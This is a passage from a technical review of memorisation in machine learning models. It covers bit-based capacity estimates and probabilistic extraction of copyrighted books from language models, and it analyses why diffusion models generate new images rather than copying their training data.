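These shortcuts change what the score measures. Leaving out a whole group of examples may also remove others that resemble x, which raises x's score. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only a quarter of the data, and models trained on less data tend to memorise more of it. They also made 60 passes through the data, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Developers of large language models normally make far fewer passes, so the scores probably overstate how much a model trained in the usual way would memorise.

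The 400 runs were feasible only because the models were small, with about 112 million parameters. More detailed questions require more runs. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained 300,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 to predict how a model would respond to any choice of training images. The scores are also averages over many models, so they describe a training procedure rather than the particular model a developer releases. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating, from a single trained model, how it would change if one example had less weight. van den Burg and Williams decided against them because the estimates can be unreliable for deep networks.

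## Measuring how much a language model has stored

Few auditors can afford to retrain a large language model even once, so they usually work with a single trained model. Text also causes problems that images don't. If a model outputs a sentence from its training data, the sentence may be a common phrase the model would have produced anyway. A model can also state a fact correctly without having stored any particular sentence that states it. One test hides a character's name in a passage from a novel and asks the model to fill it in, but Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) point out that a model may identify the book without having memorised its wording. Sampling is also partly random, so a single output shows little about how often a model would produce a stored passage.

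Researchers use two main measures of how much a language model has stored. One is an estimate of how many bits of its training text the model holds, and the other is the probability that the model will continue a passage word for word.

### Memorisation as saved bits

A language model can serve as a compression program. If it gives a text probability p, an encoder that has the model can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by the number of bits the model saves in this way. Part of the saving comes from knowing the language in general, so they subtract whatever a reference model of the data would also save. They call the remainder unintended memorisation:

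unintended memorisation of x = log₂ max(p(x), r(x)) − log₂ r(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the trained model assigns to the text x, and r(x) is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The result is zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the trained model does.

Suppose the training text contains a ten-digit phone number. A reference model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so encoding the number takes 33 bits. If the trained model gives each digit a probability of 0.9, encoding it takes 1.5 bits, and the model has memorised about 32 bits of the number. After "once upon a", both models give "time" a high probability, so that word adds almost nothing to the amount memorised.

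This measure requires only a reference model, whereas van den Burg and Williams's leave-one-out score requires retraining. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on more data as the reference. The measure misses memorisation when the reference model has memorised the same passage, so a famous speech that both models can recite would score close to zero.

*How much can language models memorize?*, a revised version of the paper, received an honourable mention at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers single out its way of separating memorisation from generalisation (*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

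### How much a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store in total by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so any bits the trained model saves in encoding them must come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding therefore takes 11 bits per token, or 704 per sequence, and no reference model can do better.

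A model trained on few sequences memorised nearly all of them. As the training set grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, and this maximum was taken as the model's capacity. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.51 bits per parameter for models that stored each parameter in 16 bits. Storing each parameter in 32 bits raised this by only about 9%, to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

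The capacity of a language model is usually given as 3.6 bits per parameter, but the number depends on the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier measured how many invented facts a transformer can store. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), they found about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment similar to that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels.

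The measure can also miss partial learning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies it to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. In one run, training reduced the encoded length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned something about random tokens. Its measured memorisation was still zero, because no training sequence took fewer than the 704 bits that guessing requires.

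At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the capacity experiment used much smaller models. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, it would hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text, at roughly four bytes per token, takes up 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much.

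Comparing the model's capacity with the size of the uncompressed text exaggerates the gap. If general knowledge of the language reduces the text to three bits per token, storing it would still take 45 trillion bits. That is about 1,600 times the model's capacity, so by this estimate too the model is far too small to store the table of counts.

On the same assumption, though, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs only 300,000 bits. The model would have room for nearly 100,000 novels if it stored nothing else. A model that is too small to memorise its whole training set therefore still has the capacity to memorise any particular book.

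### When the data exceed the capacity

A model that has reached its capacity on random data can only spread the same number of bits over more sequences. Passages of real text share patterns, and a model can save more bits by learning these patterns than by storing individual passages. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of deduplicated web text. Unintended memorisation grew until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model began to generalise. The loss on new text showed double descent, starting roughly when the training set exceeded the model's capacity.

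Morris and colleagues also gave the models the beginnings of training passages and counted how often the models produced the exact continuation. Models with very small training sets could complete nearly all of their training passages. Models with the largest sets completed training passages no more often than unseen passages, so the researchers conclude that these models' successes with training passages were due to generalisation.

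In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) think this kind of result has made people distrust extraction too much. They argue that the supposedly unseen text may include near-duplicates of training text, and that a negative result for one extraction method is not evidence about others. Even if average rates are equal, the model may still have memorised individual passages. Morris and colleagues also removed duplicates, so their result is only weak evidence about passages that occur hundreds of times in a training set.

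### The probability of extracting a passage

The standard extraction test prompts the model with the start of a training passage, picks the most probable token at every step and checks whether the output matches the rest of the passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used tests of this kind in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, the passage appears more often in that data or the prompt is longer.

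The answer is only yes or no, however, and it can be misleading. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed calculating the probability of the exact continuation instead. If the real continuation consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, t₅₀, this is

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

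No sampling is necessary. The auditor runs the model once over the real text and reads off the probability of each token.

The product of the token probabilities, p, is small unless the model gives almost every token a high probability. Fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each give a p of 0.5%. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model had a p of 14.3%, so it would produce the exact text about once in seven attempts. The standard test misses this passage because the most probable continuation differs slightly from the book.

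Extraction probability p is closely related to the first measure, since −log₂ p is the number of bits needed to store the continuation with the model's help. A p of 0.1% corresponds to about 10 bits for the whole 50-token passage.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models with publicly available parameters. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and half by hand. The hand-picked books included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

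They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each window and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average. A book's coverage is the proportion of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

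Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were exceptions. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, had 96.3% coverage of the first Harry Potter book. Coverage at stricter thresholds varies between models and between books. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
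|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorised more, but models of similar size could differ widely. For *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, coverage was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek 67B. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorised more of particular books than older ones.

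An average over random passages hides how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. If a model memorised one book in 200 completely and nothing from the others, its average would be 0.5%. We therefore can't infer from a low average that a model hasn't stored a particular book, or from one stored book that it has stored the rest. The 200 books the researchers tested don't give a reliable average for Books3, because half of them were picked by hand.

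Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with prompts of 50 tokens to nearly 80% with prompts of 800. For other books, coverage began to level off well short of 100%, so a long prompt doesn't make every passage extractable.

High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that someone could extract a whole book from the model, because the method supplies the real text before every passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of the opening chapter. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations in parallel, and used the model's output as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact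 copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

### Predictable text

As with images, one can control for predictable text by testing the model on similar material that it can't have seen in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* makes this comparison for OLMo 2 32B, whose training set is public. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of the training data and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and generated the continuation by always choosing the most probable next token.

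| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens, but very few at 50. The 0.04% rate comes from a single match, on text the model had probably seen in training after all.

The same control reveals when a prompt supplies the information that a model appears to have stored. Some researchers search for any prompt that makes a model output a target sentence, and count the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the target. By this test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's release.

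For books, the same researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author. They removed quotations from older works and used the highest probability in the later book as the threshold for memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The 0.1% threshold in the 200-book study is therefore extremely cautious, and the study probably undercounts memorisation. But each new threshold comes from a single control book, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

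By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but most of that text would never appear in practice. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the threshold and can be produced in a realistic number of attempts.

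If a model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would still have to supply about 70 bits to recover it. Such a passage has left a trace in the model, but it isn't memorised in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense unless there is another way to reconstruct it. The distinction may matter in court, because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward.

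Requiring an exact match causes the opposite error, because it excludes a copy with one changed word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), allowing small differences raised the proportion of extractable Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Duplicated text and unknown training sets

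A model can reproduce a passage from a book without having been trained on the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations that appear widely online, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorised them from other sources. To show that a model has memorised a particular book, an auditor needs passages that occur nowhere else, and has to search the web or the training set to check.

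Duplication probably also explains much of the difference between books. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and Krone-Martins, 2025) found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, and popular books are likely to appear more often in training data, both whole and in quotations. Popularity is only a proxy for the number of copies, so measuring the effect of duplication directly requires a training set in which researchers can count the copies.

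Most developers don't disclose their training data, so auditors can study models with public training sets, such as OLMo 2, or use books published after a model's training ended as controls. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books from 2025. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations exceeded the 0.1% threshold. It is therefore reasonable to treat high probabilities for long, distinctive passages as evidence that a model trained on that text. On this basis, Cooper and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had trained on at least parts of some books in Books3. Low probabilities don't show that a book was absent from the training data, since the Llama models trained on Books3 but reproduced almost nothing from most of the books.

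## Measuring how far a trained network is from the optimum

Researchers can calculate the empirical optimum for a diffusion model and compare it with the trained network's output on individual noisy images. Auditors of language models have to infer what the network has stored from the probabilities it assigns.

### Calculating the gap

For each noisy image, a program computes the optimum's weighted average over all n training images. For CIFAR-10, this requires calculating 50,000 distances in 3,072 dimensions, or about 150 million multiplications, which a modern computer does in well under a second. The average has to include every image the network trained on, including altered copies. Many developers flip training images at random, which doubles the number of images in the average. Bertrand and colleagues turned flipping off when they measured the gap, to keep the optimum simple.

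The program then gives the same noisy image to the network, squares the difference between the two outputs and averages over many images at each noise level. If the inputs are noisy training images, this average equals the network's training loss at that noise level minus the lowest possible loss. A falling training loss therefore means that the network is approaching the optimum on noisy training images, but not necessarily on other inputs.

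The comparison can also use noisy held-out images, or the partly denoised images that the sampler passes through. At high noise, the choice makes little difference. Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized held-out image is 10 units from its nearest training image. At noise level 5, noisy versions of the training image are about 277.1 units from the clean training image, with a spread of 3.5, and noisy versions of the held-out image are about 277.3 units from that same clean image, too close to tell apart by distance. At noise level 0.1, the distances are 5.5 and 11.4, with a spread of less than 0.1. At this lower level, the network never trains on anything like the noisy held-out image, so it could match the optimum almost perfectly on noisy training images and do something quite different on noisy held-out ones.

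### More images than the network can fit

Bertrand and colleagues trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 10 to 10,000 images, for 50,000 steps each. They compared the network's velocity with the optimal velocity on noisy training images, at times from t = 0 (pure noise) to t = 1 (a clean image).

With n = 10 training images, the network matched the optimum closely. The gap widened as n grew, mainly around t = 0.15 and near t = 1. The gap near t = 1 is expected because the optimal velocity grows without limit there. Around t = 0.15, the optimum is changing from an average of many training images to a single one.

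With up to about 3,000 images, the networks still reproduced their training sets. Above that, the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image rose substantially. So the networks stopped copying as their fit to the optimum got worse. FID would have been misleading, because the network trained on 1,000 images had a low FID even against test images.

Bertrand and colleagues attribute the change to the network's limited capacity, but the experiment can't separate capacity from training time. Every network processed 6.4 million noisy images, so training used each image 640,000 times with the smallest set and 640 times with the largest. With more training, the network trained on 10,000 images might have fitted the optimum too. Bertrand and Massias present both explanations and leave open whether image models have enough capacity to memorise real data sets. The full-size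 CelebA data set contains about 23 billion pixel values, whereas experiments on memorisation normally use a few thousand shrunken images.

### Switching from the optimum to the network

To find out which of the two failures matters, Bertrand and colleagues built a hybrid sampler that follows the exact optimum from pure noise until a chosen time τ, then follows the network to the end. They ran it on CIFAR-10 and on 64-pixel-wide faces, using the same 256 starting noises for every τ. They measured novelty as the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image in the features of a trained network.

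Up to τ = 0.2, the hybrid's images were as new as the network's own. Beyond that they moved closer to the training set, and from τ = 0.4 they were almost identical to the training images that the optimum alone would have produced, even though at τ = 0.4 the network still controlled the remaining 60% of the path. The network's failure to fit the optimum near t = 1 therefore can't explain why its images are new.

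Late steps could still cause copying. A sampler that switched the other way, from the network to the exact optimum, would always end on a training example because the optimum does. The hybrid shows that a network that generates new images from pure noise will complete a training image if given a partly denoised version of it.

### Do random training targets prevent copying?

During training, the network's target is the one clean image that the program added noise to, not the weighted average of the training images. For a given noisy input, these targets vary, but their average equals the optimum. In the earlier example with training points −1 and +1, an input of 0.2 at noise level 1 has the target +1 60% of the time and −1 the other 40%. Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization through variance* that diffusion models would not generalise well without this randomness.

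A network sees only a finite number of random targets, so what it learns contains errors. The errors are largest in the gaps between training examples, where the targets vary most. If the training examples are −1 and +1, for instance, the target at the midpoint is equally likely to point to either one at every noise level. The errors alter the sampling paths, and some paths end in the gaps. Vastola calculated the resulting distribution, averaged over many training runs, for linear models and for very wide networks. In the linear case, the size of this effect depends on the ratio of the number of features to the number of random training draws, and the effect vanishes as the number of draws grows while the number of features stays fixed.

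The theory fits the known fact that models more readily copy isolated images, which have no close neighbours to compete with, and duplicated images, which outweigh their neighbours. But Vastola's demonstrations use three or four training points in one or two dimensions, and the theory leaves out U-Nets and realistic training. The type of features also affected which gaps the model filled, so the randomness alone doesn't determine the result.

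Bertrand and colleagues object that in high dimensions the targets are hardly random for most of the path. On CIFAR-10, a single training image comes to dominate the optimum before t = 0.2, and on another set of photographs this happened earlier for larger images. Their objection doesn't settle the question, because in the hybrid sampler experiment new images originated in the same short stretch where the targets are random.

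They therefore tested the idea directly by replacing the usual target with a weighted average over up to 1,000 training images, made up of the source image and others drawn at random. (Averaging over the whole training set at every step would have taken too much computation.) The new target has the same mean as the old one and a lower variance. FID improved slightly on both CIFAR-10 and faces, against training and test images alike, and it improved more when the average included more images. If randomness produced generalisation, the lower variance should have made the models worse.

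The test has two weaknesses. FID can't detect copying, so the models may have copied more. The averaging also removes little randomness from the gaps that Vastola's argument depends on. Suppose only two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images could plausibly have produced a noisy input. A random selection of 999 others will include the second image only about 2% of the time, so the target is nearly always the source image alone, as it would be without averaging. The averaging works well only at very high noise, where thousands of images have similar weights. A stricter test would use the exact optimum as the target and count copies.

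### Training covers only part of the space

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs such a test as part of a broader argument about where networks match the optimum. In high dimensions, the noisy versions of a training image all lie close to a thin shell of radius σ√d around it. At most noise levels the shells around different images don't overlap, and training practically never produces a point outside them. On a shell, the optimum returns the image at the centre.

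The exact minimiser of the loss is unique, as the derivation showed, but functions that differ from it only outside the shells have almost the same training loss. An inductive bias can therefore determine what the network does outside the shells, much as it does in benign overfitting. Song and colleagues call this selective underfitting, because the network fits the optimum on the shells and differs from it elsewhere.

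They checked this on four sizes of SiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. The larger networks came closer to the optimum on the shells but moved further from it at the points the sampler visited. The largest network also recovered the original from a noisy training image at noise levels up to about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Any good denoiser would return nearly the same picture at low noise, so only recovery towards the upper end of that range is evidence of memorisation. Those levels match the result from the hybrid sampler, whose images began to turn into copies after τ = 0.2, which is 0.8 on this scale. The match is only approximate, because SiT works on compressed images instead of pixels.

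Song and colleagues also found that sampling paths leave the shells after the first few steps. This alone explains little, because any path to a new image has to leave the shells. Noisy versions of a new image lie outside them, like those of the held-out image in the example above.

Their experiment on the training region is better evidence. They calculated the exact optimum for a small set of ImageNet images, then trained networks to match it on noisy versions of images from larger and larger sets. The networks generated new images when the inputs came only from the small set, as in ordinary training, but learned to copy that set when the inputs came from a much larger one, although the target function was the same. This happened with every architecture they tried.

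The networks therefore had enough capacity to represent a function that copies, at least for a set of that size. With ordinary inputs they didn't learn to copy, because training never covered the places the sampler visits. The result also counts strongly against Vastola's argument, because the target was the exact optimum, with no randomness in it, and the networks with ordinary inputs still generated new images. Song and colleagues acknowledge that what determines the network's output outside the shells is still unexplained.

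### The noise levels at which copying starts

At high noise the shells overlap so much that they also cover noisy versions of new images. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, used this overlap to work out the noise levels at which a network can learn to copy. They compared three denoisers for CIFAR-10: a network trained on all 50,000 images, a network trained on only 1,000, and the exact optimum for the same 1,000. By the ratio test, 92.2% of the samples from the network trained on 1,000 images were copies, while none of the samples from the network trained on 50,000 were.

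They also gave all three denoisers noisy test images and applied the ratio test to their single-step outputs. The exact optimum turned nearly every test image into a training image at noise levels below 0.3. The network trained on 1,000 images did this most often at noise levels between 1.1 and 5.3, about 26% of the time, and almost never at very low noise. So a network can copy training images in nearly all its samples and still be far from the optimum when given unseen images with little noise.

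Next, they combined the two networks in one sampler, using one for most of the path and the other for a limited range of noise levels.

| Range handed to the other network | Copies, mainly the 1,000-image network | Copies, mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Whether the sampler copied depended on which network handled the middle range of noise levels. Dodson and colleagues explain this with two quantities that can be estimated from the data without training a network. The first is the largest weight in the optimum's average, which shows whether a single training image dominates. The second is coverage, the proportion of noisy held-out images that fall within the shell of some training image. At high noise, coverage is complete but no image dominates, so a network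 can match the optimum without copying. At low noise, one image dominates, but the shells contain almost no noisy held-out images, so the network doesn't learn to copy there. Both quantities are high in the "danger zone" between these two ranges.

The range in the table is wide, and most of a picture takes shape within it, so the swap alone is weak evidence of which noise levels matter. A training experiment is more informative. On 2,000 pictures of cars, an ordinary network copied in 78.8% of its samples. When Dodson and colleagues left out noise levels 1 to 5 during training, copying fell to 0.7%, and FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35. The network still had to denoise at those levels when it generated images, so it relied on what it had learned at higher and lower ones. On 1,024 small grey faces, leaving out the danger zone and a margin around it cut copying from 75% to 9%, but there the choice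 of range meant trading off copying against image quality.

This seems to conflict with the hybrid sampler result, which pointed to the early part of generation, mostly because one study measures time and the other measures noise level. In flow matching, time t corresponds to noise level (1 − t)/t, so the noise level is already below 8.4 by t = 0.11. The hybrid's images turned into copies at times 0.2 to 0.4, which correspond to noise levels 4 to 1.5. If the two studies scale pixel values the same way, those levels lie inside the danger zone for the cars.

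### Overfitted denoisers and sampling paths

If sampling paths avoid the places where the network matches the optimum, longer training could make the denoiser overfit without bringing its samples closer to the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) report this in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, the first version of a paper they later retitled *Beyond Sample Copying*. At intermediate noise levels, their networks' error on held-out images eventually began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

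To explain why this happens at intermediate noise, they use a simple model of an imperfect denoiser, which knows the position of each training example only to within a Gaussian error of size δ. Its output for a noisy input y is

D_δ(y, σ) = (δ²·y + σ²·D̂(y, σ̃)) / (σ² + δ²), where σ̃² = σ² + δ²

and D̂(y, σ̃) is the empirical optimum at the slightly higher noise level σ̃. With training points −1 and +1, an input of 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the formula gives the following values:

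| Noise level σ | Empirical optimum | Imperfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.28 |

The imperfect denoiser noticeably favours the training examples only when σ is close to δ, and if δ is large enough it never does. The model explains the position of the peak but not why generated images look good, because a sampler that followed this denoiser would return training examples with noise of level δ added, not new pictures.

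Kaiser and Kollmann then compared single denoising steps with whole sampling paths, using networks trained on ImageNet and a version of FID with newer image features. For the single steps, they denoised noisy training images and noisy held-out images, and measured how far each set of results lay from its own originals. The gap between the two distances grew steadily with training. For the sampling paths, they generated images from pure noise and measured their distance to the training images and to the held-out images. The gap between these distances levelled off or shrank. The same happened when they stopped the sampler at an intermediate noise level and finished with a single denoising step. They concluded that sampling paths rarely pass through the regions where the denoiser overfits.

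The metric could also have produced this result. The second comparison uses the same set of generated images for both distances, so the triangle inequality keeps those distances close even if the network copies its training images. The first comparison is not constrained this way because it uses a different set of outputs for each distance. Kaiser and Kollmann also leave open why the noisy images along sampling paths would preserve generalisation.

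### Transformers trained on a pool of regression tasks

Nobody has a formula for the correct denoiser for photographs, so researchers can measure how far a network is from the empirical optimum but not how far it is from the correct denoiser. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on a problem where both the empirical optimum and the correct answer are known.

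Each training sequence is a list of pairs (x, y) from one regression task, in which y = w·x plus random noise of variance v. The transformer is not given the weight vector w, which defines the task, and has to predict each y from the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a pool of M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, which is analogous to the training set.

For this pool, the best possible prediction uses a weighted average of the weight vectors, Σᵢ pᵢ·wᵢ, where the pᵢ are the softmax of −Σₖ(yₖ − wᵢ·xₖ)² / 2v. This is the same kind of formula as the optimal denoiser, with tasks in place of images. If the tasks can be any vector drawn from a standard bell curve, the best prediction is instead ridge regression, which uses

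ŵ = (XᵀX + vI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y is the list of their outputs. Suppose the pool contains only the weights −1 and +1, and a new task has the weight 0.5. As the pairs accumulate, the pool's optimum settles on +1, the nearest task it knows, while ridge regression settles on 0.5.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the training pool and kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error on tasks from the pool was close to that of the pool's exact optimum, and it couldn't solve new tasks. With a large enough pool, it matched ridge regression and could solve new tasks. To do so, it departed from the function that minimises its training loss, as image models do when they generate new pictures.

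In a smaller version of the transformer, the change came at about 2^11.5 tasks, or roughly 2,900. Above that number, the learning curves looked like those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. Training for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar curves for the same number of tasks, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain why the small transformer departed from the pool's optimum.

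## Testing whether the architecture explains the gap

Raventós and colleagues could identify the function their transformer learned instead of the optimum because statisticians already had a formula for it. For photographs, researchers have to propose a formula. They choose a property of the architecture that might keep a network away from the empirical optimum, such as locality, and derive an exact formula for the function that minimises the training loss among those with this property. They then start the formula and a trained network from the same noise and compare the finished pictures. If the property explains the gap, the pictures should match.

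### The best denoiser that sees only a patch

Kamb and Ganguli applied this method to convolutional networks, imposing locality and translation equivariance. Locality changes the derivation of the optimum in only one place. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so we can work out the best value for each pixel separately. But the denoiser's value at pixel p may now depend only on N(p), a square patch of the noisy image centred on p. The best estimate is still a weighted average over the training images:

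D_local(y)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(y, p)·aᵢ[p]

Here aᵢ[p] is the value of training image aᵢ at pixel p. The weights wᵢ(y, p) are the softmax of −‖y[N(p)] − aᵢ[N(p)]‖² / 2σ², the same expression as before except that the distance is measured only within the patch. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights, and the largest weights at distant pixels can belong to different training images.

In a simple example, the training set has two images with two pixels each, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and generation starts from the noisy image (0.2, −0.3). The unconstrained optimum uses both pixels together, and because their sum is negative, it ends at (−1, −1). If each pixel's update depends only on its own value, the first moves to +1 and the second to −1, giving (+1, −1), which is not in the training set. But locality doesn't guarantee that a new image fits the data distribution. If the two pixels always match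 in that distribution, (+1, −1) is wrong.

Equivariance on its own does much less. The best equivariant denoiser is the empirical optimum for a training set enlarged with every shifted copy of every image, so it can generate only shifted training images. When Kamb and Ganguli impose both properties, the network has to apply the same function to every patch, wherever the patch lies. The average then runs over patches from all positions q in all training images:

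D_both(y)[p] = Σᵢ Σ_q vᵢ,q(y, p)·aᵢ[q]

where the weights vᵢ,q are the softmax of −‖y[N(p)] − aᵢ[N(q)]‖² / 2σ². For CIFAR-10 this is an average over 51.2 million patches, because each of the 50,000 images has 1,024 positions.

Real convolutional networks aren't perfectly equivariant. They usually fill the space beyond the image's edge with zeros, so a patch containing some of these zeros shows how close it is to the border. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by comparing edge patches only with edge patches at the same distance from the border, and corner patches only with patches from the same corner.

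They also prove that, if the sampling path settles down, every pixel in a picture generated by these formulas ends with exactly the value at the centre of one training patch, the one most similar to the pixel's own surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic. Their simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training image and 3 × 3 patches. A picture is then a possible result if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, since each pixel shares its colour with at least six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself. A picture 32 pixels wide has 16 such stripes, and each can be black or white independently, so the two training images give at least 65,536 valid pictures.

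### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a U-Net and a ResNet, on four sets of small images. The ResNet was a plain stack of eight convolutional layers with shortcut connections. They generated 100 pictures from each network and compared each picture with the formulas' predictions from the same noise. They measured the match by r², the share of variation in pixel values that a prediction accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect match.

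The formulas have one setting, the width of the patch at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli chose it by running the trained network on separate images and picking the width at which the formulas' estimates best matched the network's. The best patches were large at high noise, later shrank to less than about five pixels across, and were 3 × 3 for the last few steps. Because of this fitting, the predictions are not fully independent of the network, but one width per noise level can't encode the content of 100 pictures.

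The table gives the median r² for each network.

| Images | Network | Local and equivariant | Local only | Unconstrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
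| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with self-attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA are the most convincing, because the unconstrained optimum predicts the pictures badly there. On FashionMNIST, the unconstrained optimum already reaches 0.80 with the U-Net, probably because all the pictures show a centred shape on a black background, so 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. These figures come from running the networks for 150 sampling steps. With 20 steps, the number used for the formulas, agreement was usually lower (0.82 instead of 0.90 for the U-Net on CIFAR-10). Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

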